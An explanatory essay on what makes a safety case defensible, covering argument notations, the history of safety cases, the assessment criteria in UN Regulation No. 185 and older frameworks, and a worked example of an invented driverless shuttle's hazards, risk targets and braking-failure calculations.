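# What Makes a Safety Case Defensible

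## What a safety case is

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The organisation that builds or operates the system writes the safety case, and a regulator or independent assessor normally examines it before the system enters service. The nuclear, offshore oil and railway industries and the military have used safety cases for decades, and makers of automated vehicles now write them too.

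*A Methodology for Safety Case Development* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1998) gives the classic definition of a safety case as a "documented body of evidence that provides a convincing and ..." for adequate safety. An argument can have one of these qualities without the other, which is much of why safety cases are hard to judge. The definition also ties the argument to one application and one environment, so a good case for a forklift in a warehouse doesn't show that it is safe on a public road.

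A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "all identified hazards are adequately managed". Evidence is the facts the case is based on, such as test results, analyses and inspection records. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, and is the part writers most easily leave out. *Safety Case Development* (Wilson, Kelly and McDermid, 1995) gives an example. A design has two duplicate control channels, and the argument is that two are enough so long as they fail independently. The evidence is failure-rate calculations and an analysis showing that no common cause would disable both channels. Without the argument, a reader could not tell why the common-cause analysis matters. Most arguments also contain assumptions, which are statements they rely on but do not prove.

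### Two ways to draw the argument

Safety engineers often draw the argument as a diagram because its structure is hard to see in long prose. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s, each claim is a "goal" and appears in a rectangle. A parallelogram beneath it holds the "strategy", which briefly explains how the lower goals together support the upper one. The chain ends in circles, called "solutions", which refer to evidence. An oval marked A holds an assumption, an oval marked J holds a justification, and a separate shape holds context, such as a definition. Solid arrowheads mean "supported by" and hollow ones mean "in the context of".

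The sample elements in the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) together form a small argument. Its strategy is to show that the designers have eliminated every hazard, and its context is the list of hazards they identified. The evidence for one hazard is a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that could cause it. An oval marked A states the assumption that the list contains all credible hazards. The whole argument depends on this assumption, and the notation makes that easy to see.

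Claims-Argument-Evidence (CAE), Adelard's own notation, has much the same structure, but its arrows run upward from the evidence to the claim. Its nodes are called claims, arguments and evidence. A "side claim" can be added to an argument to justify the step from the lower claims to the upper one. In the hazard example, the side claim would be that the list of hazards is complete, and it would need its own support. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that writers often omit side claims when they outline a case, though a real application would need them. According to Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, a writer may also omit the argument node if the intended audience understands the approach well. This is risky, because someone who challenges the case five years later may not belong to that audience.

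The choice between the notations matters less than their supporters might think. The computer scientist John Rushby compared them in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (2015), a long study of assurance cases, the general term for arguments of this kind about safety, security or any other critical property. He found that CAE puts more emphasis on justifying each step and GSN puts more on the structure of the whole argument. He criticized both for not defining exactly what some of their elements mean, including assumptions. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group itself points out that a tidy diagram does not make an argument true.

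### From Windscale to Piper Alpha

The traditional response to an industrial accident was to add a rule. In 1862 the beam of a pumping engine broke at Hartley Colliery in Northumberland and blocked the only shaft, and 204 miners suffocated. Two years later a new law required at least two shafts or outlets for every seam, as the judge Lord Cullen recalled in *The Development of Safety Legislation* (1996).

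The safety case grew out of a different approach, which the nuclear industry adopted first. In 1957 a plutonium-producing reactor at Windscale, in north-west England, caught fire and burned for several hours. The fire led to Britain's first Nuclear Installations Act and to a nuclear inspectorate, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The British nuclear industry began writing safety cases for its designs in the same period, and 1965 legislation made them compulsory.

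In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens set out the general principle that whoever creates a risk is responsible for controlling it, and that regulations should set goals without prescribing how to meet them. In 1974 a poorly executed modification failed at a chemical plant in Flixborough. Several tonnes of cyclohexane escaped and exploded, killing 28 people. British officials drafted rules for hazardous sites, but before these were in place, dioxin was released at Seveso in Italy. British chemical plants had to write safety reports from 1984 under a European directive, as the offshore safety official Peter Wilkinson recounts in *Safety Cases* (2002).

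Offshore oil operators in Britain were not required to produce safety cases when explosion and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea in July 1988, killing 167 people. The first of the 106 recommendations from Lord Cullen's inquiry was that regulations should require operators to submit a safety case for each installation (Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*). Regulations followed in 1992. Rushby reports that within a decade reportable accidents in the British offshore industry fell by more than 75%. Because the inquiry made so many other recommendations, safety cases are unlikely to account for the whole fall. Some improvements are easier to attribute to them. Wilkinson describes one operator who, while preparing a case for a 1970s platform, realised that long stretches of pressure-relief pipework had no emergency shutdown valves, and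 spent about £6 million on modifications.

Early nuclear safety cases were narratives about a design and the reasons for it. In the late 1970s, Britain was considering an American reactor design that used computers in its safety-critical shutdown system. Engineers had no good way to fit computer systems into the narrative, so they added an explicit argument to explain how the evidence met the safety goals. As these arguments became too complicated to review in prose, notations were developed for them.

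### How it differs from following the rules

Under a prescriptive rule, the authority decides what makes the system safe. Wilkinson cites British regulations of 1965 that forbade anyone to use a power press after its tools were set until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device. An inspector only has to check whether the test took place. He contrasts this with the Factories Act of 1961, which required every dangerous part of machinery to be "securely fenced" but did not specify which parts were dangerous or what kind of fence was sufficient. A safety case leaves even more to the operator, who chooses the measures, selects the evidence and has to argue that they suffice.

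Prescriptive rules have a respectable record. Power-press accidents fell dramatically under the 1965 rules, though Wilkinson doubts they would have without active inspectors. DO-178C, the guidelines for airliner software, lists 71 objectives for the most critical code but gives no explicit argument that meeting them makes the software safe. Yet Rushby wrote in 2015 that faulty software, as distinct from faulty requirements, had not caused any serious airliner incident. The list presumably rests on an unstated argument, which long experience has tested.

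That experience is less useful when the system is new. Nobody has decades of accident records for driverless vehicles to build a checklist from. This helps explain why the drafts behind UN Regulation No. 185 on automated driving rely more on the safety case than on strict pass/fail tests, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). In the regimes Wilkinson describes, an accepted safety case still binds the operator by law, and running the plant in any other way is an offence.

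### Defensible, persuasive, safe

According to Wilson and colleagues, a safety case is meant to set out a "clear, comprehensive and defensible argument". Defensible means, first, that an outsider can inspect the argument. When Wilson and colleagues studied industrial cases, they often had to annotate and cross-reference the documents to find the argument, though it was frequently convincing. Key individuals kept the assumptions and the reasons for design decisions in their heads. In the researchers' experience, the cases were normally sound, but a case that depends on an engineer's memory is no longer defensible once that engineer retires. Automated driving has the same problem. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) urges developers to make such insider knowledge explicit so that certification agencies and approval authorities can assess the argument.

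The argument must also hold up when someone who did not write it asks questions. One sample diagram in the GSN standard gives a primary protection system the strictest development grade, SIL 4, and its backup only SIL 2. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group says a reviewer could reasonably ask whether those grades suit the hazards. A defensible case contains the answer, or its authors can supply it without changing the conclusion.

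A safety case can be persuasive without being defensible, because persuasiveness depends on the audience. A confidently written case can convince a reader who lacks the time or expertise to object, and the official review of the 2006 loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft warned of safety cases that lead to over-confidence. Readers can tell whether a case is defensible only by trying hard to find fault with it.

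Whether the system is actually safe is a separate question. Wilkinson reports that regulators found well-managed installations with poor safety cases, and poor installations whose cases made conditions look better than they were. Rushby's *Indefeasible Assurance* includes a philosophical version of this problem, an old puzzle in which Alice looks at a clock that reads two. It is two o'clock, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier, so her belief is true by luck. Similarly, a shuttle may never have hit anyone only because nobody has yet stepped in front of it.

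No safety case can make it certain that a system is safe, since that would take omniscience. Rushby argues in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases* that the best people can reach is a belief so well justified that they cannot imagine new information that would change their minds. That standard is demanding, but it depends on the reviewers' imagination, so a defensible case can still turn out to be wrong.

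### A driverless shuttle

Consider an invented driverless shuttle that carries passengers on city streets at up to 40 km/h. Its case needs some further vocabulary.

A hazard is a condition or behaviour of the system that can lead to harm. Here the hazard is that the shuttle keeps moving towards someone who is crossing the road, and the harm is the collision. A safety goal is a top-level requirement to prevent a hazard or keep it tolerably rare. In this case, the shuttle must not strike a crossing pedestrian. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which an automated system is designed to work. The shuttle's ODD is the mapped streets of one district, by day or night, in dry weather or rain but not in snow or fog.

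The safety concept is the set of design measures and operating limits meant to meet the safety goal. For the shuttle, these are cameras, radar and laser sensors, an emergency braking function with a backup, and the 40 km/h limit. The concept can fail because of a fault, such as a broken brake line, or a functional insufficiency, which is a shortfall in what the system can do even when nothing is broken. For example, low sun may dazzle a working camera and the software may fail to detect a woman in a grey coat.

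An integrity level sets how rigorously a system must be developed, based on the risk involved. Car makers use four grades, ASIL A to D, and the shuttle's emergency braking is graded D, the strictest. Residual risk is the risk that remains after these measures. It includes the risk of hitting a child who runs out from behind a parked van two metres ahead, because no brake could stop the shuttle in time. Loba and colleagues explain that the standards for road vehicles allow for this by defining safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. The shuttle's operator therefore does not have to promise that no collision will ever happen.

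In outline, the operator's case consists of a top claim and five claims that support it:

1. Within its ODD, the shuttle does not strike crossing pedestrians, except at a rate low enough to tolerate.
2. The sensors and software detect a person who is crossing, or about to cross, early enough for the shuttle to stop. The evidence is recorded drives and track tests with moving dummies.
3. From any permitted speed, the brakes stop the shuttle within the distance that detection leaves. The evidence is a stopping-distance calculation and brake tests on dry and wet roads.
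4. If a component fails, or conditions move outside the ODD, the shuttle comes to a safe stop. The evidence is a failure analysis and tests in which engineers disable parts on purpose.
5. Competent people specified, built and tested the shuttle, and control every change to it, with the rigour that its integrity levels demand. The evidence is audit reports and review records.
6. Monitoring in service reveals when any of these claims stops being true, and the operator acts on what it finds. The evidence is the monitoring plan and the operating logs.

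In GSN, the first claim would go in the top rectangle, with the ODD attached as context. Claims 2 to 4 concern the safety concept, and claim 5 concerns the development approach, meaning the processes, methods, tools, people and checks behind the product. Ovals would contain several assumptions, including that the street map is up to date and that the roads are no more slippery than the test track. Claims 2 and 3 both depend on the distance at which the shuttle first detects the pedestrian. If the sensor team and the brake team use different distances, the shuttle can fail to stop even when each team has good evidence for its own claim.

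## The criteria by which a safety case is judged

Several bodies have published criteria that an assessor can use to judge the shuttle operator's case. The most detailed set for automated driving is in UN Regulation No. 185. Older sets come from a British automotive group, the UK's nuclear regulator and the inquiry into the loss of the RAF Nimrod. These sets were written for very different machines, but most of their criteria address four questions: whether the safety concept is sufficient, whether the development approach is sound, whether the assumptions hold, and whether the evidence is diverse and relevant.

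### What UN Regulation No. 185 requires

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body usually called WP.29, adopted the regulation on 24 June 2026. On 30 July the UN notified the members of a 1958 treaty on vehicle approvals, who have six months to object, so in early December 2026 the regulation was still formally a draft. It fails only if more than a fifth of the members object, according to the notice from the United Nations (2026). Otherwise it takes effect at the end of January 2027, except in countries that have objected or have given notice that they will not apply it yet. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave the wait as roughly one month, which does not match this procedure.

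According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the manufacturer has to show through a safety case and a safety management system (SMS) that its driving system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. An SMS is the organisation's audited set of processes for managing safety over a product's whole life. The European Union's earlier rules for fully automated vehicles supplement performance tests with the manufacturer's documentation because the systems are so complex.

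Section 7 of the regulation covers what the manufacturer must supply. Much of this belongs to the safety concept, which includes design measures, operating limits and an account of how the manufacturer identified the situations that the vehicle must cope with. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes passages that list three types of situation: nominal, critical and failure. For the shuttle, a trip down an empty street is nominal, a pedestrian stepping off the kerb in front of it is critical, and a dead camera is a failure. The manufacturer must find such situations with data, expert knowledge and random variation. Each method misses different situations. For example, recorded drives contain only what has already happened, and experts can list only what they can imagine.

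The manufacturer must then explain which scenarios it selected for testing, including some in which the system must abandon normal driving and come to a safe stop. The case also contains the plans for verification (checking that engineers built what they specified) and validation (checking that they specified the right thing). These plans must give the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage", where coverage means how fully the tests represent the conditions the vehicle will meet. Under this wording, the manufacturer chooses both the measure and the target.

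Other provisions concern what the vehicle does after something breaks. In the regulation's twin text, described below, a June 2026 amendment summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) has the manufacturer describe how a driving feature responds to failures. The feature might use a fallback mode, redundant parts or systems of different kinds, or it might switch off some functions. Another paragraph covers the vehicle's "end states". According to GlobalAutoRegs, Canada has proposed replacing that term with "possible vehicle resting positions", such as stopped in lane, on the shoulder or in a parking spot. The difference matters to the shuttle's passengers because stopping in lane just past a blind bend may be better than driving on without cameras, but the operator should not simply call it a safe state.

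### When assessors may call a case robust

Paragraph 8.3.1.4, in the section on assessment, sets conditions for treating a safety case as robust. Under point (g), the test evidence must provide "reasonable coverage of foreseeable operating conditions and events" in the intended area, including conditions at and beyond the boundaries of the ODD. The shuttle operator therefore can't leave fog out of the case just because the ODD excludes it. Fog can roll in while people are on board, and the operator needs evidence of what the shuttle does then.

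Assessors also check whether simulation, track tests and road tests together cover enough to support the claims, and whether the tests are suitable in terms of "coverage, consistency, and relevance". One kind of test can fill a gap left by another. For example, engineers can simulate a child running out in front of the shuttle, which would be too dangerous to test with a real child.

Foretellix, which sells tools for measuring coverage, calls coverage a pass/fail criterion and states flatly that miles driven are not evidence. The wording it quotes is less strict, because "reasonable" does not set a threshold. An assessor can reject a case for thin coverage, but must argue that the coverage is unreasonable, and the manufacturer can dispute that.

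Assessors can run their own tests to confirm the manufacturer's results. When choosing scenarios, they may start from the description of the system, its safety concept and the claims in the safety case, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of a European Commission proposal to explain paragraph 8.3.3.1. A specific claim is easier to test than a vague one. If the manufacturer claims in the shuttle's safety case that the software detects a crossing adult at 40 metres in rain, the assessor can set up exactly that scenario. Under the draft of the twin regulation, authorities could also require demonstrations, audits or additional tests, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

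### The twin regulation, the guidance and the gaps

At the same session, WP.29 adopted a second text, Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26. The two texts have largely the same content, but the GTR falls under a separate 1998 treaty, whose members include the United States. Its section numbers are lower by two, so paragraph 7.3.1.13 of Regulation No. 185 corresponds to 5.3.1.13 of the GTR. This matters when checking quotations, because commentators mix the two texts up.

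Under the 1958 treaty, an authority must approve the vehicle type, while the GTR leaves each country to fit the rules into its own system. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the American road safety agency, explains that each signatory should start a process to incorporate some or all of the GTR, and must give its reasons in writing if it decides it cannot. GlobalAutoRegs reports that China is basing a national regulation on the draft GTR and adding more detailed provisions. The United States is so far only preparing to update its voluntary guidance. It is considering a safety case chapter, among other topics, and the public can comment until 31 July 2027.

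A guidance document accompanies both texts. It covers the structure of a safety case, the evidence for each requirement and the reporting of problems in service, and is intended to get manufacturers and authorities in different countries to interpret the rules in the same way. An earlier draft, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, was meant to explain the requirements without adding obligations. WP.29's working party on automated vehicles (GRVA) submitted a version dated 13 November 2026 to the forum's November session. In September, the drafters had expected adoption in March 2027.

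Guidance of this kind cannot correct the rules themselves, which need some correction. In a paper of 30 September 2026, the United Kingdom compared the requirements in sections 6 and 7 of Regulation No. 185 with the assessment provisions in section 8. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, it found requirements that no assessment provision covers, assessment provisions with no matching requirement, and some cases where the two do not correspond at all. It raised the options of keeping section 8 as it is, aligning it with the other sections, simplifying it, merging it into them or removing it.

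Because of these mismatches, a manufacturer may have to document something that no assessor has to examine, and an assessor may fault a case for lacking something that nobody told the manufacturer to include. Until the countries involved settle the matter, a careful manufacturer will write its case to satisfy both sections. A second phase of work, whose topics include the safety case, is due to produce amendments by January 2029.

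### Three older sets of criteria

MISRA, a British consortium best known for its rules on programming car software, published guidelines for automotive safety arguments in 2019. They divide the argument into four parts. The first explains why the shuttle will be safe enough if it meets its safety requirements, and the second shows that it meets them. The third justifies the means that engineers used, such as their methods and tools, and the fourth justifies the organisational environment. This structure is good because it separates setting the wrong requirements from failing to meet them, which are easy to confuse. A team can meet every requirement and still build a dangerous vehicle if the requirements were wrong.

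The 2019 guidelines covered only the safety case required by ISO 26262, the standard on faults in vehicle electronics, so a case could satisfy them without addressing functional insufficiencies, such as a camera dazzled by low sun. The criteria worked well for conventional cars but missed one of the main ways a driverless car can hurt people. MISRA's working group published a separate argument for functional insufficiencies in 2020, and MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024) covered vehicles with high and full driving automation.

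The UK Office for Nuclear Regulation's guidance for inspectors lists eight attributes of a good safety case: intelligible, valid, complete, evidential, robust, integrated, balanced and forward-looking. In this guidance, a valid case describes the plant as it is today, including how people run it, even if that differs from the original design. A balanced case reports weaknesses and uncertainties as well as strengths. A forward-looking case shows that the plant will stay safe for a stated lifetime, even as its parts age. "Robust" refers to the plant, which should have several layers of protection and adequate margins, whereas in Regulation No. 185 it refers to the safety case.

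Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 Nimrod Review recommended that safety cases be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite, or SHAPED for short. Haddon-Cave also wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that the people writing them would look for danger instead of trying to prove safety.

Four of the six SHAPED words concern the document itself. An operator could satisfy them with a short, clear and easily found safety case for the shuttle that never considers fog. They still matter, because no one can challenge an argument buried in thousands of pages. They are also in tension with Regulation No. 185, which requires a manufacturer to document its scenario methods, coverage targets, simulation tools and much else. The best compromise is probably a short main argument that the people responsible can read in full, with most of the evidence in supporting documents.

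"Home-grown" means that the people who know and operate the system should write its case, rather than outside consultants. This may become an issue for automated driving, since a car maker can buy the driving system from a supplier, and will struggle to defend its own argument if it cannot examine the supplier's. In October 2026 a paper from the United Kingdom and its Vehicle Certification Agency set out initial thoughts on approving such a system separately from the vehicle, so that authorities would not have to repeat the same assessment for every vehicle type. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the paper also lists possible withholding of information and unclear legal responsibility among the difficulties.

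### Four questions

The table sorts the criteria by the question that each one mainly helps to answer.

| Question | Regulation No. 185 and GTR No. 26 | MISRA's 2019 argument | Nuclear attributes | SHAPED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the safety concept sufficient? | Comparison with a competent and careful driver; response to failures | Rationale, satisfaction | Complete, robust | Proportionate |
| Is the development approach sound? | Safety management system; verification and validation plans | Means, environment | Valid, as far as it covers how people run the plant | Home-grown |
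| Do the assumptions hold? | Limits of simulation tools; tests at and beyond the ODD boundary; monitoring in service | No separate part | Valid, forward-looking | None |
| Is the evidence diverse and relevant? | Coverage, consistency and relevance across three kinds of testing | No separate part | Evidential, balanced | None |

"Intelligible", "integrated" and the SHAPED words about the document have no row in the table. They describe what a reader needs before asking any of the four questions. A reviewer who can't follow the argument, or can't trace how its parts depend on each other, can't tell whether the concept is sufficient.

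The questions about the concept and the development approach have the firmest basis. Two of MISRA's four parts fall under each. A case needs answers to both, since neither makes up for the other. A disciplined team can still build a shuttle with too few sensors, and a clever design is worth little if nobody controls changes to its software.

Assumptions get less attention than they should. The older lists don't name them, although a nuclear safety case stops being valid as soon as the plant no longer matches its description. The UN rules cover some assumptions. For instance, a June 2026 amendment to the GTR has manufacturers document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations. The shuttle's assumption that its street map is up to date should be documented in the same way, because roadworks can make it false overnight.

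The word "diverse" has the least support in the published criteria. They require relevant evidence, and the UN rules require three kinds of testing, but three kinds of test can share a mistake. Suppose the shuttle's engineers tune their simulator with data from the test track. If the dummies on the track reflect radar better than people do, the simulated pedestrians will too, and both sets of results will look better than they should. The GTR mentions "diversity of systems", but this refers to the use of different technologies in the vehicle. Diversity of evidence must therefore be justified on other grounds, mainly that errors are easier to catch when they do not occur together.

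### What an assessor can check, and what needs judgement

Some criteria are questions that two competent assessors would answer the same way, such as whether the manufacturer has documented a method for generating scenarios and whether the tests reached the coverage target. Assessors can also check whether different parts of a case are consistent, for example whether they use the same detection distance for the shuttle.

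*Assessing a Safety Case* (2026), a paper on automated driving, takes this kind of checking further by considering two kinds of support for each claim. Procedural support means that a formal process backs the claim, and implementation support means that people have followed that process. An assessor can establish most of this from records. If the shuttle's operator claims to control every software change, there should be a written procedure and, for each change, a signed review. The reviews may still be careless, and finding that out takes someone who understands the software.

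Calculations are also partly checkable. Suppose the shuttle is travelling at 40 km/h, or about 11 metres per second, on a wet road. It takes half a second to react and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared. It covers about 5.6 metres before the brakes act and 15.4 metres while braking, or 21 metres altogether. If the sensors detect a pedestrian at 25 metres, the shuttle stops with 4 metres to spare. Anyone can confirm the arithmetic, but it is harder to judge whether 4 metres per second squared is a fair figure for a street covered in wet leaves. An assessor might ask for brake tests on leaves, but someone still has to decide how slippery a street the tests should represent.

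The most important criteria tend to need this kind of judgement. Nobody can look up what level of residual risk is unreasonable, and the regulation does not fix how to compare a system with a competent and careful human driver. A manufacturer might model an attentive driver's reaction time, for example, or compare its crash rate with that of human drivers in the same city. Under a proposed explanation in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers may use or combine different approaches, none of which is presumed better, but should explain how they determined and applied the concept. This flexibility is sensible while methods are still developing, but it means that two manufacturers can meet the same standard using different benchmarks. University of York's *Making the case for safety* (2020) puts the definition of "safe enough" before the evidence that a system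 meets it, and a manufacturer that chooses its benchmark after seeing the results gets that order wrong.

Judgement is slow and open to dispute, so people are tempted to replace it with something easier to check. A July 2026 proposal for the guidance on safety management systems would have made a small change of this kind. The draft said that one element "ensures the existence of effective communication channels", and the proposal would have focused instead on whether the channels exist. An auditor can verify that in an afternoon, but without the word "effective", a reporting hotline that engineers are afraid to call would meet the criterion.

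New designs can move a question from the first group to the second. In some driving systems, a single AI model does everything from interpreting the camera images to deciding how to steer. Japan has proposed a review of how the UN rules should treat these "end-to-end" systems, because outsiders can see little of how the model decides and may be unable to reproduce its behaviour or find the root cause of an accident. When a system has separate parts for detection and braking, an assessor can check whether the detection distance is at least as long as the stopping distance. A single model may have no detection distance to check, so the assessor relies more on tests of the whole vehicle and on a judgement about whether they were the right tests.

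The 1958 treaty also makes each judgement more consequential, because its members recognise each other's approvals. GlobalAutoRegs records that Switzerland asked whether the regulation's competence requirements also apply to authorities that receive another country's approval, and the United Kingdom replied that they apply only to the authority that grants it. If one authority judges the coverage reasonable, the vehicle can therefore be allowed on the roads of many countries. GRVA has set up a workshop, due to run until November 2028, in which countries can compare how they apply the rules.

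## Showing that the safety concept is sufficient

To defend the shuttle's safety concept, the operator has to show that its measures are enough. If the sensors, brakes, backup and speed limit all perform as specified, the shuttle should hit crossing pedestrians no more often than its target allows. Engineers list the hazards, set a safety goal and a target rate for each one, choose measures, and turn those into requirements for individual components. Then they check that the component requirements together imply the goals. A mistake at one step carries into the later ones, so the components may meet all their requirements and still not protect against a hazard that nobody listed.

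### Finding the hazards

The analysis starts from a description of the ODD and what the vehicle is supposed to do there, and should produce a list of situations in which a particular behaviour could hurt someone. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) describes each hazardous scenario by what the vehicle is doing, what is happening around it and which action it selects. For example, the shuttle is driving down a street, a man steps off the kerb, and the shuttle keeps its speed.

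To find such combinations, analysts go through the vehicle's decisions one at a time. For each decision, they compare what is on the road with what the software has registered, and work out what would follow from each possible action. They may find that the shuttle could carry on and hit the man if the software has not registered him, or that it could brake hard for a man who isn't there and be hit by the car behind.

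The description of the ODD needs the right amount of detail. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area, where the ODD description mentions only "people". Children and adults differ in ways that affect safety, so they should have separate entries. But every extra distinction multiplies the combinations, and eventually there are too many to analyse.

One good way to keep the list of hazards manageable is to ignore causes at first, since a pedestrian is hurt just as badly whether a wire broke or a neural network failed to recognise a coat. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, leave rain out of the hazard analysis because it makes a late stop more likely but does not change the harm a collision does. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) takes the same approach to systems that use machine learning,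 and describes hazards and safety goals only in terms of the vehicle's behaviour.

This step fails when the analysts miss a hazard. Later calculations are unlikely to reveal the omission, because a hazard that isn't on the list has no target, measures or tests.

### Setting the target

The next step combines the hazards with data on how much harm happens today. It produces safety goals, each with an integrity level and, for automated driving, usually a target rate.

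Under the EU's rules for fully automated vehicles, the manufacturer sets its own acceptance criteria. A footnote gives an indicative figure of one death per ten million hours of operation (10⁻⁷ per hour). Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, warn against relying too heavily on this figure. It is an aggregate for buses, coaches, trucks and cars, so it may not suit a particular vehicle on particular streets. Accident records are also incomplete, and drivers in fatal crashes are not typical of competent and careful drivers. Ciuffo and colleagues suggest comparing a shuttle with buses and a robotaxi with taxis, and choosing a stricter threshold where the data are poor.

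Suppose the shuttle's operator tolerates at most 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour from all hazards combined. It has to divide this limit among the hazards, because ten hazards that each reached the full limit would together cause ten times the tolerable harm. The operator allots a tenth of the limit to crossing pedestrians and, to be cautious, counts every failure to brake for one as a death. The target is then at most 10⁻⁸ such failures per hour, or one in 100 million hours.

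Engineers determine the integrity level in a separate procedure, by rating the severity of the harm, how often the situation arises, and whether the driver or anyone else could still prevent the harm. A table in ISO 26262, the standard on faults, turns the three ratings into an ASIL grade. If engineers merge several similar goals, the combined goal takes the highest grade among them, according to *Towards Automated Safety Requirements Derivation Using Agent-based RAG* (2025), which describes an attempt to automate this work with language models. Werling and colleagues point out that the table is based on the same level of risk for each hazard, however many hazards there are, so it does not keep the total risk within a budget.

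A wrong safety target is hard to spot later because the work based on it will appear to succeed. For example, if human drivers rarely hit anyone in the shuttle's unusually quiet district, a system that meets a national average could make those streets more dangerous.

### Faults and functional insufficiencies

The safety concept has to cover functional insufficiencies as well as faults. ISO 26262 addresses hardware and software faults, while ISO 21448 addresses functional insufficiencies and foreseeable misuse.

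ISO 26262 assumes that the description of the intended behaviour is already safe. In an example from Werling and colleagues, the description does not require the car to slow down for bad road surfaces, so driving into a pothole at full speed is not a malfunction, and the analysis will not lead to any protection against it. The standard also expects engineers to fix every error they find. This suits ordinary software but not perception, because even a very good detector will sometimes miss a person.

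These gaps matter less when there is a driver. For a lane-keeping assistant, engineers can limit the steering force so that the driver can always correct it. A failure rate of, say, once every 1,000 hours is then acceptable, and road tests can demonstrate such a rate. At Level 3 on the industry's scale of automation, the car drives itself under certain conditions and the driver has to take over only on request. At Level 4, the shuttle's level, nobody has to take over. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026) concludes that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are insufficient from Level 3 upwards.

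Two newer documents are meant to fill the gap. The International Organization for Standardization published ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), to replace a technical report from 2020. It covers how to define acceptable risk, derive safety requirements from it and design for safety from the start. It also covers requirements outside the driving system, such as training for users and instructions for first responders. This addition is useful because if the shuttle's concept depends on a depot worker cleaning the sensors every morning, someone has to write that down as a safety requirement too.

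ISO/PAS 8800 adapts the older standards to machine learning and puts more weight on data and tools, which mainly concern the development approach. Its use for the safety concept is limited because it starts from error rates that the learned component has to achieve, and someone must already have derived these from the target for the whole vehicle. According to Werling and colleagues, ISO 21448 recommends this derivation but is vague about how to do it. A manufacturer could therefore follow both documents and still be unable to explain how its detector's error rate relates to the vehicle's collision rate.

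Werling and colleagues also object to separate safety concepts for faults and insufficiencies, because the same software usually contains both and a second sensor can help against either. Their case for a single concept is convincing, at least where no driver is ready to step in. The measures against each problem still differ, though, because engineers can remove a bug but can usually only make a missed detection rarer.

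### Choosing measures and dividing up the requirements

For each hazard, the engineers can accept the risk, change the product, or require the system to behave safely. Werling and colleagues give examples of all three, with invented figures. A tree falling in front of a car in a motorway traffic jam would cause a severe injury about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ times per hour even if the car did not react, so they accept the risk. Automatic lane changes would need a lower failure rate than the planned sensors could realistically achieve, so they drop the feature. For a car that partly blocks the lane, they require the system to avoid a collision.

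Changing the product is often the most effective choice. If the shuttle's operator lowered the speed limit from 40 to 25 km/h, the wet-road stopping distance would fall from 21 metres to less than 10, under the same assumptions about reaction time and braking. However, if human drivers also have fewer accidents under the restricted conditions, a target based on their record becomes stricter.

Engineers then turn the vehicle's requirements into requirements for its parts. Hawkins and colleagues do this in tiers. At each tier, they use the requirements from above and the current design to derive requirements for the next level of components. For example, the requirement to stop before reaching a crossing pedestrian becomes a detection distance for the sensors and a deceleration for the brakes. If a bought-in sensor can't detect pedestrians at that distance, the engineers have to change the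 design and derive the requirements again.

A safety requirement can lose some of its meaning when it is broken down into lower-level requirements. In the top-level requirement, "pedestrian" means anyone on foot whom the shuttle might hit. In a lower-level one, it may mean an object that labellers marked as a pedestrian in the training data, which may not include a child on a scooter. Hawkins and colleagues therefore require an explanation of why meeting the lower requirements would be enough to meet the higher one, not just a cross-reference between them.

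One way to check this is to assume every component only just meets its requirement and see whether the goal still holds. The check is simple for distances, since the shuttle has to detect a pedestrian from farther away than its stopping distance, but failure rates are easier to get wrong.

### When both channels miss the same person

Suppose a pedestrian enters the shuttle's path once every 100 hours, and the main perception channel misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000. A backup channel with its own sensor can also apply the brakes, and it fails 1 time in 100. These figures are invented.

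If the two channels fail independently, the shuttle fails to brake at a rate of

1/100 per hour × 1/10,000 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁸ per hour.

The concept exactly meets its target. But now suppose that 5% of the main channel's misses have a cause that also blinds the backup. In the other 95%, the backup still fails 1 time in 100. When the main channel misses someone, the chance that the backup fails too is

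0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595.

The rate becomes about 6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, six times the target, even though neither channel has become less reliable overall. The shuttle can therefore miss its goal even if each channel meets its own requirement.

| Share of main-channel misses that also blind the backup | Backup's failure rate in the remaining cases | Failures to brake per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
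| 5% | 1 in 100 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 5% | Never fails | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ |

The table's third row shows that even a backup that never failed independently of the main channel would leave the rate at five times the target. The operator therefore has to reduce the shared causes of failure or make the main channel miss fewer people.

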